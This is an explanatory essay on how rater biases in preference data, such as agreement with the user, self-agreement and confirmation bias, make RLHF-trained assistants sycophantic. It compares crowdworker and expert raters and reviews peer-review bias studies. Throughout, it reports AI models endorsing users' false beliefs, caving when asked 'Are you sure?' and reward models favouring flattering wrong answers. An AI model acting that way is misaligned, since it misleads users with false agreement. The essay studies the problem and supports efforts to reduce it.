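# Agreement, anchoring and confirmation biases among expert evaluators

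## What is the agreement bias in preference data, and why turn to experts?

Agreement bias is the tendency of human raters to favour an answer because it matches the user's belief or the rater's own, when another answer is more accurate. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from these ratings. If raters reward agreement often enough, an assistant can become sycophantic, which means it tends to endorse a user's stated or implied view when that view is false or unsupported.

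Many of these raters have been crowdworkers, whom companies pay to rate answers without requiring any knowledge of the subject. One proposed remedy is to replace them with experts, people with professional training in the subject, such as physicians for medical answers. Whether that would help depends on how experts treat claims they already believe.

### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

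Suppose a user asks a language model why Georgia grows more peaches than any other American state. The premise is false, since California grows the most. The model produces two answers. Answer A attributes Georgia's lead to its soil and climate. Answer B points out that California is ahead, then explains how Georgia got its reputation. A rater reads both and marks the one they think is better. Records of such choices are called preference data.

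Developers collect these choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method. Many rating screens let the rater say how strongly she prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to "A over B" before training. The training data then doesn't show how sure she was about the peaches, or why.

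Next, developers train a reward model on the preference data. A reward model is a model that gives any answer a score, r. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

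The reward model is then used to train the assistant. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters tended to pick answers like A, the reward model may score agreement above correction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training then makes the assistant more sycophantic than it was before.

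Lambert points out that a choice between two answers is only relative. If both answers had accepted the Georgia premise, the rater could not have rewarded a correction, however much she knew about peaches.

### Why a rater might pick the wrong answer

Say the rater picks A. She could have several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

She may know that California leads and still prefer the answer that agrees with the user, perhaps because it feels kinder. This is user-agreement, a preference for the answer that matches the view in the prompt, whatever the rater believes. Or she may prefer A because she herself believes that Georgia leads, which is self-agreement. Changing the prompt so that the user says California leads distinguishes the two. A rater moved by user-agreement now switches to the California answer, while one moved by self-agreement stays with Georgia.

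Anchoring means staying too close to a value, label or premise that came first, and it doesn't require a prior belief. A rater with no opinion about peaches reads "Georgia" in the prompt, takes it as her starting point, and adjusts too little when Answer B contradicts it. A score left by an earlier rater could influence her in the same way. Researchers call it automation bias when she accepts a machine's on-screen recommendation over better evidence or her own correct judgment.

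Confirmation bias means seeking, crediting or scrutinising evidence differently depending on whether it supports what one already believes. Our rater, convinced about Georgia, might skim A and then search B for mistakes, or demand a source for the California claim but not for the Georgia one. Confirmation bias can lead to self-agreement, but self-agreement can also occur without it. A rater who starts from a wrong belief may choose A even after reading both answers with equal care.

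These causes all look identical in the data, which record only "A over B", so separating them takes extra information, such as what the rater believed beforehand. Author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, makes this even harder because the user's belief and the rater's belief are the same. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether to separate the two roles to avoid sycophancy. Separating them is awkward in a long conversation, which has to continue in real time, because the user would have to wait for a second person to rate each answer.

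### The first measurements

The standard starting point is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers mostly at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when asked "Are you sure?" The researchers then investigated whether human ratings could be part of the cause.

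The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written, and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature shifted the raters' choices with the others held fixed. It predicted 71.3% of the choices set aside for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors.

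That result is easy to overstate. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, truthfulness also helped, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement. The labelling was also close to author-coupled, since the person who chose between answers in Anthropic's early interface had also held the conversation, according to Lambert. The regression therefore cannot separate a preference for answers that agree with the user from a preference for answers that agree with the rater.

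In a second, more direct experiment, Sharma and colleagues compiled 266 common misconceptions and sorted them by the probability that the model Claude 2 gave each of being true. The peach claim is in the hardest group. For each misconception, they produced a sycophantic answer. To make it as persuasive as they could, they prompted a model to deceive the reader, sampled 4,096 answers, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this answer with two kinds of truthful answer.

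The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of misconceptions. This often-quoted figure compares a polished paragraph with a single line, so length and polish could explain much of it. A truthful answer that explains the user's error is a fairer comparison. The reward model usually scored that answer higher than the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

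Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and they saw only the fairer comparison. They also tended to choose the truthful answer and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts, so they had no misconception of their own to defend, and the instructions told them not to look anything up. When they chose the false answer, it was most likely because they could not tell it was false or already believed it. They may have wanted to please the user, but that seems less likely.

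Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need methods that "go beyond using unaided, non-expert human ratings". Most of the remedies they list address the lack of aid, for example by giving raters AI assistance or having models debate each other in front of a judge. They did not test experts. They also found sycophancy in the model before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contribute to it and that better ratings alone would not remove all of it.

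### Agreement that the user has earned

Agreeing with a user is often correct. If the user had said that California produces the most peaches, the agreeing answer would have been right, and so would a rater who chose it. A measure that counts every agreeing answer as evidence of bias will therefore overstate the bias.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) centered their analysis at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, on this point. A language model picked out the claims in users' messages and gave each a label, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. The same model rated every answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The researchers then measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer in three public datasets. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer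 was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Visitors to an open website that compares models | Annotators in five countries |
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
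| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preference data only partly support the popular account of sycophancy, which is that raters like agreement and models learn to flatter them. If that were the whole explanation, raters should favour the agreeing answer nearly everywhere, including where the user is wrong. But ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, close to an even split.

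Much of the remaining preference is also for agreement that is appropriate. Margins on valid factual claims are positive in every dataset. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting, the margin fell to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked unwarranted disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was 4.1 points less likely than the rejected one to wrongly attack a valid claim. Some of the apparent taste for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

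Agreement bias is still a problem in places, most clearly in Chatbot Arena, where the margin is 23.4 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. On the same kind of claim, Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Who made the choices and what they were asked to do may explain part of the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question and vote for whichever answer they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to pick the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Community Alignment's annotators compared four answers at a time in a project designed to study differences in values, which may have made them more reflective.

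The comparison is only weak evidence that a better-chosen group of raters would fix the problem, because the three datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters. Chatbot Arena, for instance, has more users who sound hostile to disagreement than either of the others, and raters generally favored validating answers more in such conversations. Community Alignment's annotators also showed the bias. Among those in the United States, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, though this rests on only 375 comparisons.

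The grading is also rough. Three different language models were used as graders, and all of them gave a positive overall margin in each dataset, but their grades often differed on which answer in a pair was more validating. Their agreement was between 0.29 and 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results for small slices are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern. The Meta team also did not train any models on these preferences, so we can't tell from their study how much sycophancy a margin of two or ten points would produce.

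### The case for expert raters

AI companies are already paying for expertise. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. The work includes grading models, but it isn't limited to comparing pairs of answers.

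The best argument for paying for experts follows from the Meta analysis. If agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, a rater has to know whether the user is wrong. A crowdworker who has never thought about peach harvests can't tell whether Answer A is right to agree. She has to go by tone, detail, confidence or a hunch, and a false answer can have a convincing tone and plenty of detail. An agricultural economist can see the error. Even self-agreement does no harm here, because the economist's own belief happens to be true.

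Hiring experts changes the labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Unlike in the Meta comparison, everyone judged the same answers. The results don't establish which group was right, however, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset. The extent to which different raters give the same items the same scores is called inter-rater reliability. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), where a value near 1 means that it hardly matters who did the rating.

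Finding out who is right requires answers with known errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, and then again with deliberate mistakes. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Raters compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which predict how often one answer will be preferred to another. Crowdworkers' choices gave full-length correct answers a rating of 1091 and answers with several major errors 1025. At those ratings, the correct answer would be expected to win about 59% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The ratings from the more educated raters, whom the study calls experts, were 1162 and 892, or about 83%.

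That is a large difference, although these experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not required to have training in the subjects at hand. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and they barely marked down an answer with one minor error (1137 against 1162). The experiment supports the claim that more educated raters catch glaring mistakes that crowdworkers let through. Subject knowledge would presumably matter more as the mistakes get subtler. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes mathematics and coding prompts on which raters without the relevant expertise could not easily determine the better answer.

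In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's developers report that its visitors agreed with experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 79% in one set and 90% in another. They attribute the gap mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The gap is modest, and in one set an expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert. But the overlooked errors matter for sycophancy, because a rater who misses an error has no reason to prefer the answer that corrects it.

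Expertise seems to help even where there is no fact to check. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how crowdworkers and experts judged supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the speaker's emotions or showed understanding. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because having more raters makes it more likely that at least one will respond this way. Still, no two experts ever disagreed in this way about the same reply.

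## How does a rater's own belief end up in the reward model?

A rater's beliefs reach the reward model only through the answers she picks, and they matter if enough other raters make similar choices. Shapira and colleagues set out the conditions under which such choices bias the reward model towards agreement.

### From choices to a reward gap

When a user states or implies something false, as in the question about Georgia's peaches, an answer can either agree with the user or correct the error. The mean reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. A positive gap means the reward model scores agreeing with the falsehood higher, on average, than correcting it.

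Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the scores gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that raters prefer A to B, and the right-hand side is the log-odds of that preference, which are positive when raters are more likely to prefer A and negative when they are more likely to prefer B.

Only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, can widen the gap between the two groups. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues therefore average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins across the mixed pairs, and use this average, B, as their measure of the raters' bias.

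They prove that B and the reward gap have the same sign. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and there are enough data, the difference in scores for every pair equals the log-odds for that pair. The average score difference over all mixed pairs is the reward gap, and the average log-odds is B, so the two are equal.

Averaging log-odds can give the opposite result from counting wins. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is about −0.09, because the absurd answer's log-odds of −4.6 outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative even when agreeing answers win nearly every comparison. The margins in the Meta analysis are based on counts of wins,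 so they don't show whether a reward model would favor agreement.

The exact fit is a strong assumption. Raters with different beliefs form a mixture, and *MiCRo* (2025), a paper on personalised reward models, argues that a single reward function can't capture such a mixture. A further theorem from Shapira and colleagues allows for this. Let ε be the average error of the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the probabilities, true and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then:

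reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is about 0.22, so a B of 0.5 would still guarantee a positive gap but a B of 0.1 would not. The term is necessary because B can be positive while the gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

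*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models and language-model judges, found that reward models preferred sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but differed from people much more on jargon and vagueness. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people, so replacing human raters with a language model could make the problem worse.

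### What training does with the gap

In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger β gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the starting model.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when agreeing has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. In other words, the agreeing answers must have larger multipliers on average than the corrections. When β is small, this reduces to the reward gap:

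change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

This time p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. If the model already corrects the user 99% of the time by saying that California grows more peaches, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 and a biased reward has little agreement to amplify. If the model agrees with the user 30% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.21.

Heavy training gives more weight to rare, very high scores, so it can have the opposite effect on agreement from light training. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine out of ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so light training increases agreement. Heavy training favors the corrections that score 5, so it reduces agreement. The reverse can also happen. If corrections score better on average but a few unusually persuasive sycophantic answers score highest, light training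 reduces agreement and heavy training can increase it.

Best-of-N selection works in a similar way without any training. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. As N grows, the result depends more on which kind of answer is common among the top scores.

### How often do reward models favour the error?

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In each prompt, the user puts some pressure on the assistant. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user disputes the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told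 to be accurate. Public reward models, trained on human preferences, then scored all 128.

Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user disputed an earlier answer.

The researchers next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. This was a fairly weak test, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the answers. Still, the answers came from a different language model than the answers used to measure the gap, so the sign carried over from one language model to another.

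They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, but they compared only one pair of models. Most prompts had a negative gap, so the sign of the gap alone can't explain the increase.

The 30–40% figure should be treated with some caution. Answers written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts contain no false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is right. The reward models are also small by commercial standards.

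A bigger limitation for the question of experts is that the experiment involved no raters. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in finished reward models, not B in the people whose choices trained them. A small reward model might score a false answer highly because its raters liked agreement, or because it lacks the relevant fact. The link from biased raters to a biased reward therefore depends on the theorems.

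### Deference and self-agreement

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for a positive B. Raters may defer to the user (user-agreement) or share the user's misconception (self-agreement). Both raise B, so the theorems apply equally to either.

The difference matters a great deal for hiring experts, as a small example shows. It is an illustration with invented numbers and is not taken from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose a rater's log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer depend on her deference to the user (d), the strength of her self-agreement (a), and the pull of visible correctness (t), meaning how far the better evidence in the correction sways her. Then her log-odds are:

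- d + a − t if she shares the user's false belief
- d − a − t if she doesn't

Let d = 0.5, a = 1.5 and t = 0.5. Raters who share the error have log-odds of +1.5 and choose the agreeing answer 82% of the time. The others have log-odds of −1.5 and choose it 18% of the time. An ordinary reward model's data doesn't include rater identities, so we have to pool the win probabilities before taking the log-odds. If 60% of raters share the error, the agreeing answer wins 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 18%, or about 56% of comparisons, and B is +0.26.

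| Raters who share the user's error | Agreeing answer wins | B | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | +0.80 | 68% |
| 60% | 56% | +0.26 | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | −1.12 | 4% |

The last column assumes that the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time and that β is 2. It also assumes that all agreeing answers are equally good and that all corrections are equally good, so a single reward function can fit the pooled choices exactly.

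Using experts works very well here. If 60% of crowdworkers have the misconception but only 10% of experts do, replacing crowdworkers with experts turns the reward for agreeing with it into a penalty. The experts are just as attached to their own beliefs as the crowdworkers, but their beliefs are true more often.

Suppose that self-agreement has no effect and raters are more deferential, with a = 0, d = 1 and t = 0.5. Every rater then has log-odds of +0.5, whatever she believes. The agreeing answer wins 62% of comparisons, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 54%. Replacing every crowdworker with an expert doesn't change these results. Expertise reduces the share of raters who are wrong, but it need not reduce their deference. A physician who knows that muscle can't turn into fat may still prefer an answer that corrects the user gently or doesn't correct the user at all.

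When both biases are present, strong deference can cancel the benefit of knowledge. If a stays at 1.5 and t at 0.5 but d rises to 2, the panel with only 10% of its raters in error produces a B of +0.18.

Expertise might also help by increasing t. An expert can often check a correction that a layperson has to take on trust, so she may give it more weight. In the example without self-agreement, raising t from 0.5 to 1.5 moves B from +0.5 to −0.5. Whether experts respond this way is an empirical question, and depends on both what they know and how they weigh accuracy against tone.

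Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through similar algebra for raters whose judgment shifts under distressing working conditions. If 20% of ratings shift by 15 percentage points in the same direction, the pooled probability shifts by three points, however many ratings there are. On an evenly matched pair, that changes the difference in reward by about 0.12. Collecting more data tends to cancel out random slips but not a consistent shift. An outdated rule that many physicians learned in medical school would produce a consistent shift.

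Majority voting can increase a shared error. In the example where 60% of raters have the misconception, taking the majority verdict of three randomly chosen raters raises the win rate of the answer that agrees with the misconception from 56% to 59%.

### When the person asking is also the rater

Under author-coupled labelling, the rater wrote the prompt, unlike the raters considered so far. If the prompt contains a sincere false belief, she holds that belief, so the share of raters who have the error is 100% on that prompt. With the numbers from the table, B rises to +1.5, and training raises agreement from 30% to 90%.

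This reasoning is behind what Shapira and colleagues call the author-coupling conjecture. They expect author-coupled labelling to produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling, in which somebody else rates the answers, but they did not test this. The conjecture also depends on self-agreement being an important part of the bias, since having somebody else rate the answers would do little about deference.

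The same problem affects experts who rate answers to their own questions. A cardiologist will write fewer prompts with false assumptions about heart disease than a layperson, but when she does write one, she is certain to share the error as a rater. If an independent panel of cardiologists rated that prompt and 10% of them made the same mistake, B would be −1.12 instead of +1.5. Much of the benefit of hiring experts comes from having raters who know better than the user, and author-coupling removes this benefit because the rater and the user are the same person.

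Author-coupling also affects what a reward model can learn from self-agreement. Two physicians, for example, may disagree about a treatment on which the evidence is divided. If each writes a prompt that assumes her own view and then picks the answer that agrees with it, the chosen answer matches the prompt in both records, so the reward model can learn to favour agreement with whoever is asking. If the physicians swap prompts and each still picks the answer that matches her own view, the answer that agrees with the prompt is rejected both times. Self-agreement therefore tends to produce sycophancy when labelling is author-coupled, and a preference for beliefs common among the raters when labelling is independent.

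The conjecture is weaker for many ordinary questions. A clinician who asks whether surgeons routinely use stents inside the skull to treat stroke has not said what she thinks, so the response may have no stated belief to agree with. Some raters deliberately put errors in their prompts to test the model, and they know the right answer. An expert who made an honest mistake might recognise it when she reads a good correction, which would mean a large t in the example.

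### How common is author-coupling?

Developers have used author-coupled labelling on a large scale. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers, producing more than a million comparisons. Meta wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible, and having annotators write them was an easy way to achieve this. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are also close to author-coupled. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company describes telling crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. This instruction may reduce deference, but it can't help a rater who believes the false answer.

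*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows that independent labelling is practical too. Its prompts come from existing collections, and three to five annotators judge each pair of answers separately. The final label is the average of the three scores that agree most closely. This reduces the influence of a rater whose scores are unusual, but not of a misconception that most raters share.

Feedback from an assistant's own users is almost always author-coupled. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update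 because users in its trials seemed to like the model. The episode is consistent with the conjecture but does not test it, because the update combined several changes and nobody compared users' ratings with those of independent raters.

Projects that recruit experts often have the same design, because experts know which questions come up in their work. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians, who typed in their own medical questions and picked the better of two answers. In about 20% of the conversations, clinicians went through several turns before choosing, which gave them more opportunity to reveal their own views. They gave reasons for only 153 of the preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

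In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 experts from 32 fields judged answers to questions they had written themselves. One expert in political science noted that more than half of all carbon emissions may have come after the UN's climate panel was founded in 1988, and asked what this shows about the efforts of the panel and of developed countries. It is easy to guess what sort of answer this expert expected. However, the experts checked each claim for factual accuracy instead of choosing a favourite answer, which probably made their expectations less likely to influence the result. When the researchers rechecked samples from engineering and medicine, they agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most kinds of label.

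*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing experts who judge answers to their own questions with independent experts. It describes a platform where researchers ask about the scientific literature and vote for one of two answers. In a quality check, a second expert from a similar field judged the same pair of answers for 400 questions and agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. When the original voters judged their pairs again at least two weeks later, they agreed with themselves 94% of the time. The difference was largest in the humanities and social sciences (78% against 96%) and smallest in healthcare (87% against 91%).

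Zhao and colleagues take the 94% as evidence that passing moods did not drive the votes. That seems right, but a mistaken belief can also last for two weeks. Some of the 12-point difference could come from self-agreement, and some surely arises because the person who asked a question knows best what she wanted to find out. To separate the two, someone would have to record what each researcher believed before she saw the answers, then check whether she voted for answers that matched that belief more often than the second expert did.

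## Do scientists rate research higher when it supports their views, and is that a mistake?

To test whether experts favor research that supports their views, a researcher has to know what they believe and show them work whose quality doesn't depend on its conclusion. Studies of peer review have come close to this. In peer review, a journal asks other scientists in the field, called referees, to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. A researcher can write one paper, reverse the results in a second version, and send the two versions to different referees. Because the methods are identical, any consistent difference in how the referees rate the methods must come from the results.

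### Reversing the results

Mahoney ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Publication Prejudices* (1977). The 75 referees he invited were all guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding people for what they do. Some psychologists were then arguing that rewards can backfire. A child who earns prizes for reading, for example, may lose interest in books once the prizes stop. Behaviourists almost uniformly denied this.

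For the paper, Mahoney invented an experiment on the question. One group of preschool children earned toys for solving more puzzles, a second played with the puzzles but earned nothing, and a third had no puzzles. Weeks after the rewards stopped, all the children could play with the puzzles. In the version that behaviourists would welcome, the rewards seemed to have done lasting good. For the unwelcome version, Mahoney swapped the labels of the first two groups, so that the rewards seemed to have done harm. Other referees saw no results, or saw ambiguous results with a discussion section arguing for or against rewards.

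Mahoney received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection, 2 acceptance with major revisions, 4 acceptance with minor revisions, and 6 acceptance.

| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results | Mixed results, welcome discussion | Mixed results, unwelcome discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
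| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed an accidental error | 25% | 71.4% | 35.7% | 53.8% | 28.6% |

Referees rated the same methods 4.2 when the result was welcome and 2.4 when it was unwelcome. One referee of the welcome version called it "an excellent paper", while a referee of the other version wrote, "There are so many problems with this paper". All five groups found the topic about equally relevant, so referees did not mark everything down because the results were unwelcome. Their recommendations were about the same for papers with welcome results as for papers with no results, which suggests that unwelcome results lowered the recommendation more than welcome ones raised it.

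The last row of the table concerns an accidental error in Mahoney's paper, which described dividing eight children evenly by three and then listed data for twelve. Both versions contained the error, but only three of the 12 referees who read the welcome results pointed it out, against ten of the 14 who read the unwelcome results. This may be the most telling finding in the study, because a rating of the methods can express a general dislike of the paper, while a referee who points out an arithmetical error has found a real fault.

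However, the groups were so small that the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more referee of the welcome version had reported the error. The referees who saw mixed results also didn't fit the pattern. They noticed the error more often when the discussion supported behaviourism, and they recommended that version less warmly. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but so could much of the main result.

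Mahoney also never asked the referees what they believed, but inferred their views from the journal they reviewed for. At least one referee may not have held the views he inferred. This referee, who saw no results, thought the paper would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children got worse. If some referees were neutral or leaned the other way, the true effect of belief would probably be larger than the averages suggest, but there is no way to check.

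Referees who read the same version also disagreed widely with each other. The intraclass correlation was 0.03 for ratings of the methods and 0.30 for the recommendation, although the referees had predicted 0.69 and 0.72. Training might help referees agree more, but Mahoney points out that they could agree perfectly because they all share the same prejudice. High inter-rater reliability on a panel of experts would therefore not rule out that they rate research higher when it supports their views.

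### Supplying the belief, or asking both sides

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, dealt with the problem of unknown beliefs in two ways. First, Koehler induced beliefs about a research question in 297 graduate students in the sciences, then had them rate reports that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. They rated the agreeing reports more favourably. The students' careers and reputations didn't depend on these beliefs, so favouring research that agrees with one's views doesn't seem to require a personal stake.

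According to the summary in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, a paper on teaching statistics, harsh criticism of the disagreeing reports did not account for the gap. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done correctly when they like its findings, and become sceptical when they don't. If so, much of the bias comes from failing to check studies with welcome findings. That fits the nine referees who did not mention Mahoney's mistake in the version whose results they liked. It fits less well with the referees' recommendations, where most of the effect came from marking down unwelcome results.

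For the second study, Koehler found people who already held opposite views. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and 131 sceptics. Roughly 75 parapsychologists (38%) and 40 sceptics (30%) replied. Each person evaluated a hypothetical telepathy experiment. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the design, including how the experimenters randomised the trials, whether they kept the sender and receiver properly apart, and whether the judges knew the right answer.

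Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their own view. The sceptics did so somewhat more, although that difference was only marginally significant. The bias therefore isn't limited to people with strange beliefs. Most scientists would say that the sceptics were right about telepathy, but the sceptics still judged the quality of an experiment partly by its result.

In both of Koehler's studies, the effect was larger for general judgments of a report than for specific, analytical ones. A rater who marks one model answer as better than another is making a general judgment. If the pattern carries over to rating model answers, raters' own views would influence preference data more than a checklist of specific errors.

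In a later conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) also report that psychological scientists' beliefs about a hypothesis influenced how they evaluated invented results. Training still helped in one respect, since graduate students and faculty could tell when an experimental result was weak and undergraduates could not.

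### Changing only the name

Some conclusions are hard to reverse without rewriting the whole argument. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, avoided this problem by changing only who had supposedly written a statement. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, most of them by prominent mainstream economists. Some participants saw a mainstream name next to a statement, others saw a name from outside the mainstream, and a separate group saw no names. For one statement the two names were Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud, and for another they were Amartya Sen and the philosopher Michael Sandel.

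On a five-point scale, agreement averaged about 3.6 with a mainstream name. It fell by 0.26 points (22% of a standard deviation) with a less mainstream name and by 0.41 points (35%) with no name. These effects are modest but not trivial. Yet 82% of the economists said at the end of the survey that one should reject a claim only on the substance of the argument. In a 2019 working-paper version, Javdani and Chang report that specialists in the relevant area were affected about as much as other economists, and that changing the name did not lower respondents' confidence in their answers.

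A less mainstream name still produced more agreement than no name did, so the economists were partly deferring to any prominent scholar. Javdani and Chang call this authority bias. The instructions may have contributed to the difference. In them, the researchers told the group without names that they had left the names out so that people would judge the content alone, which could have made this group more critical.

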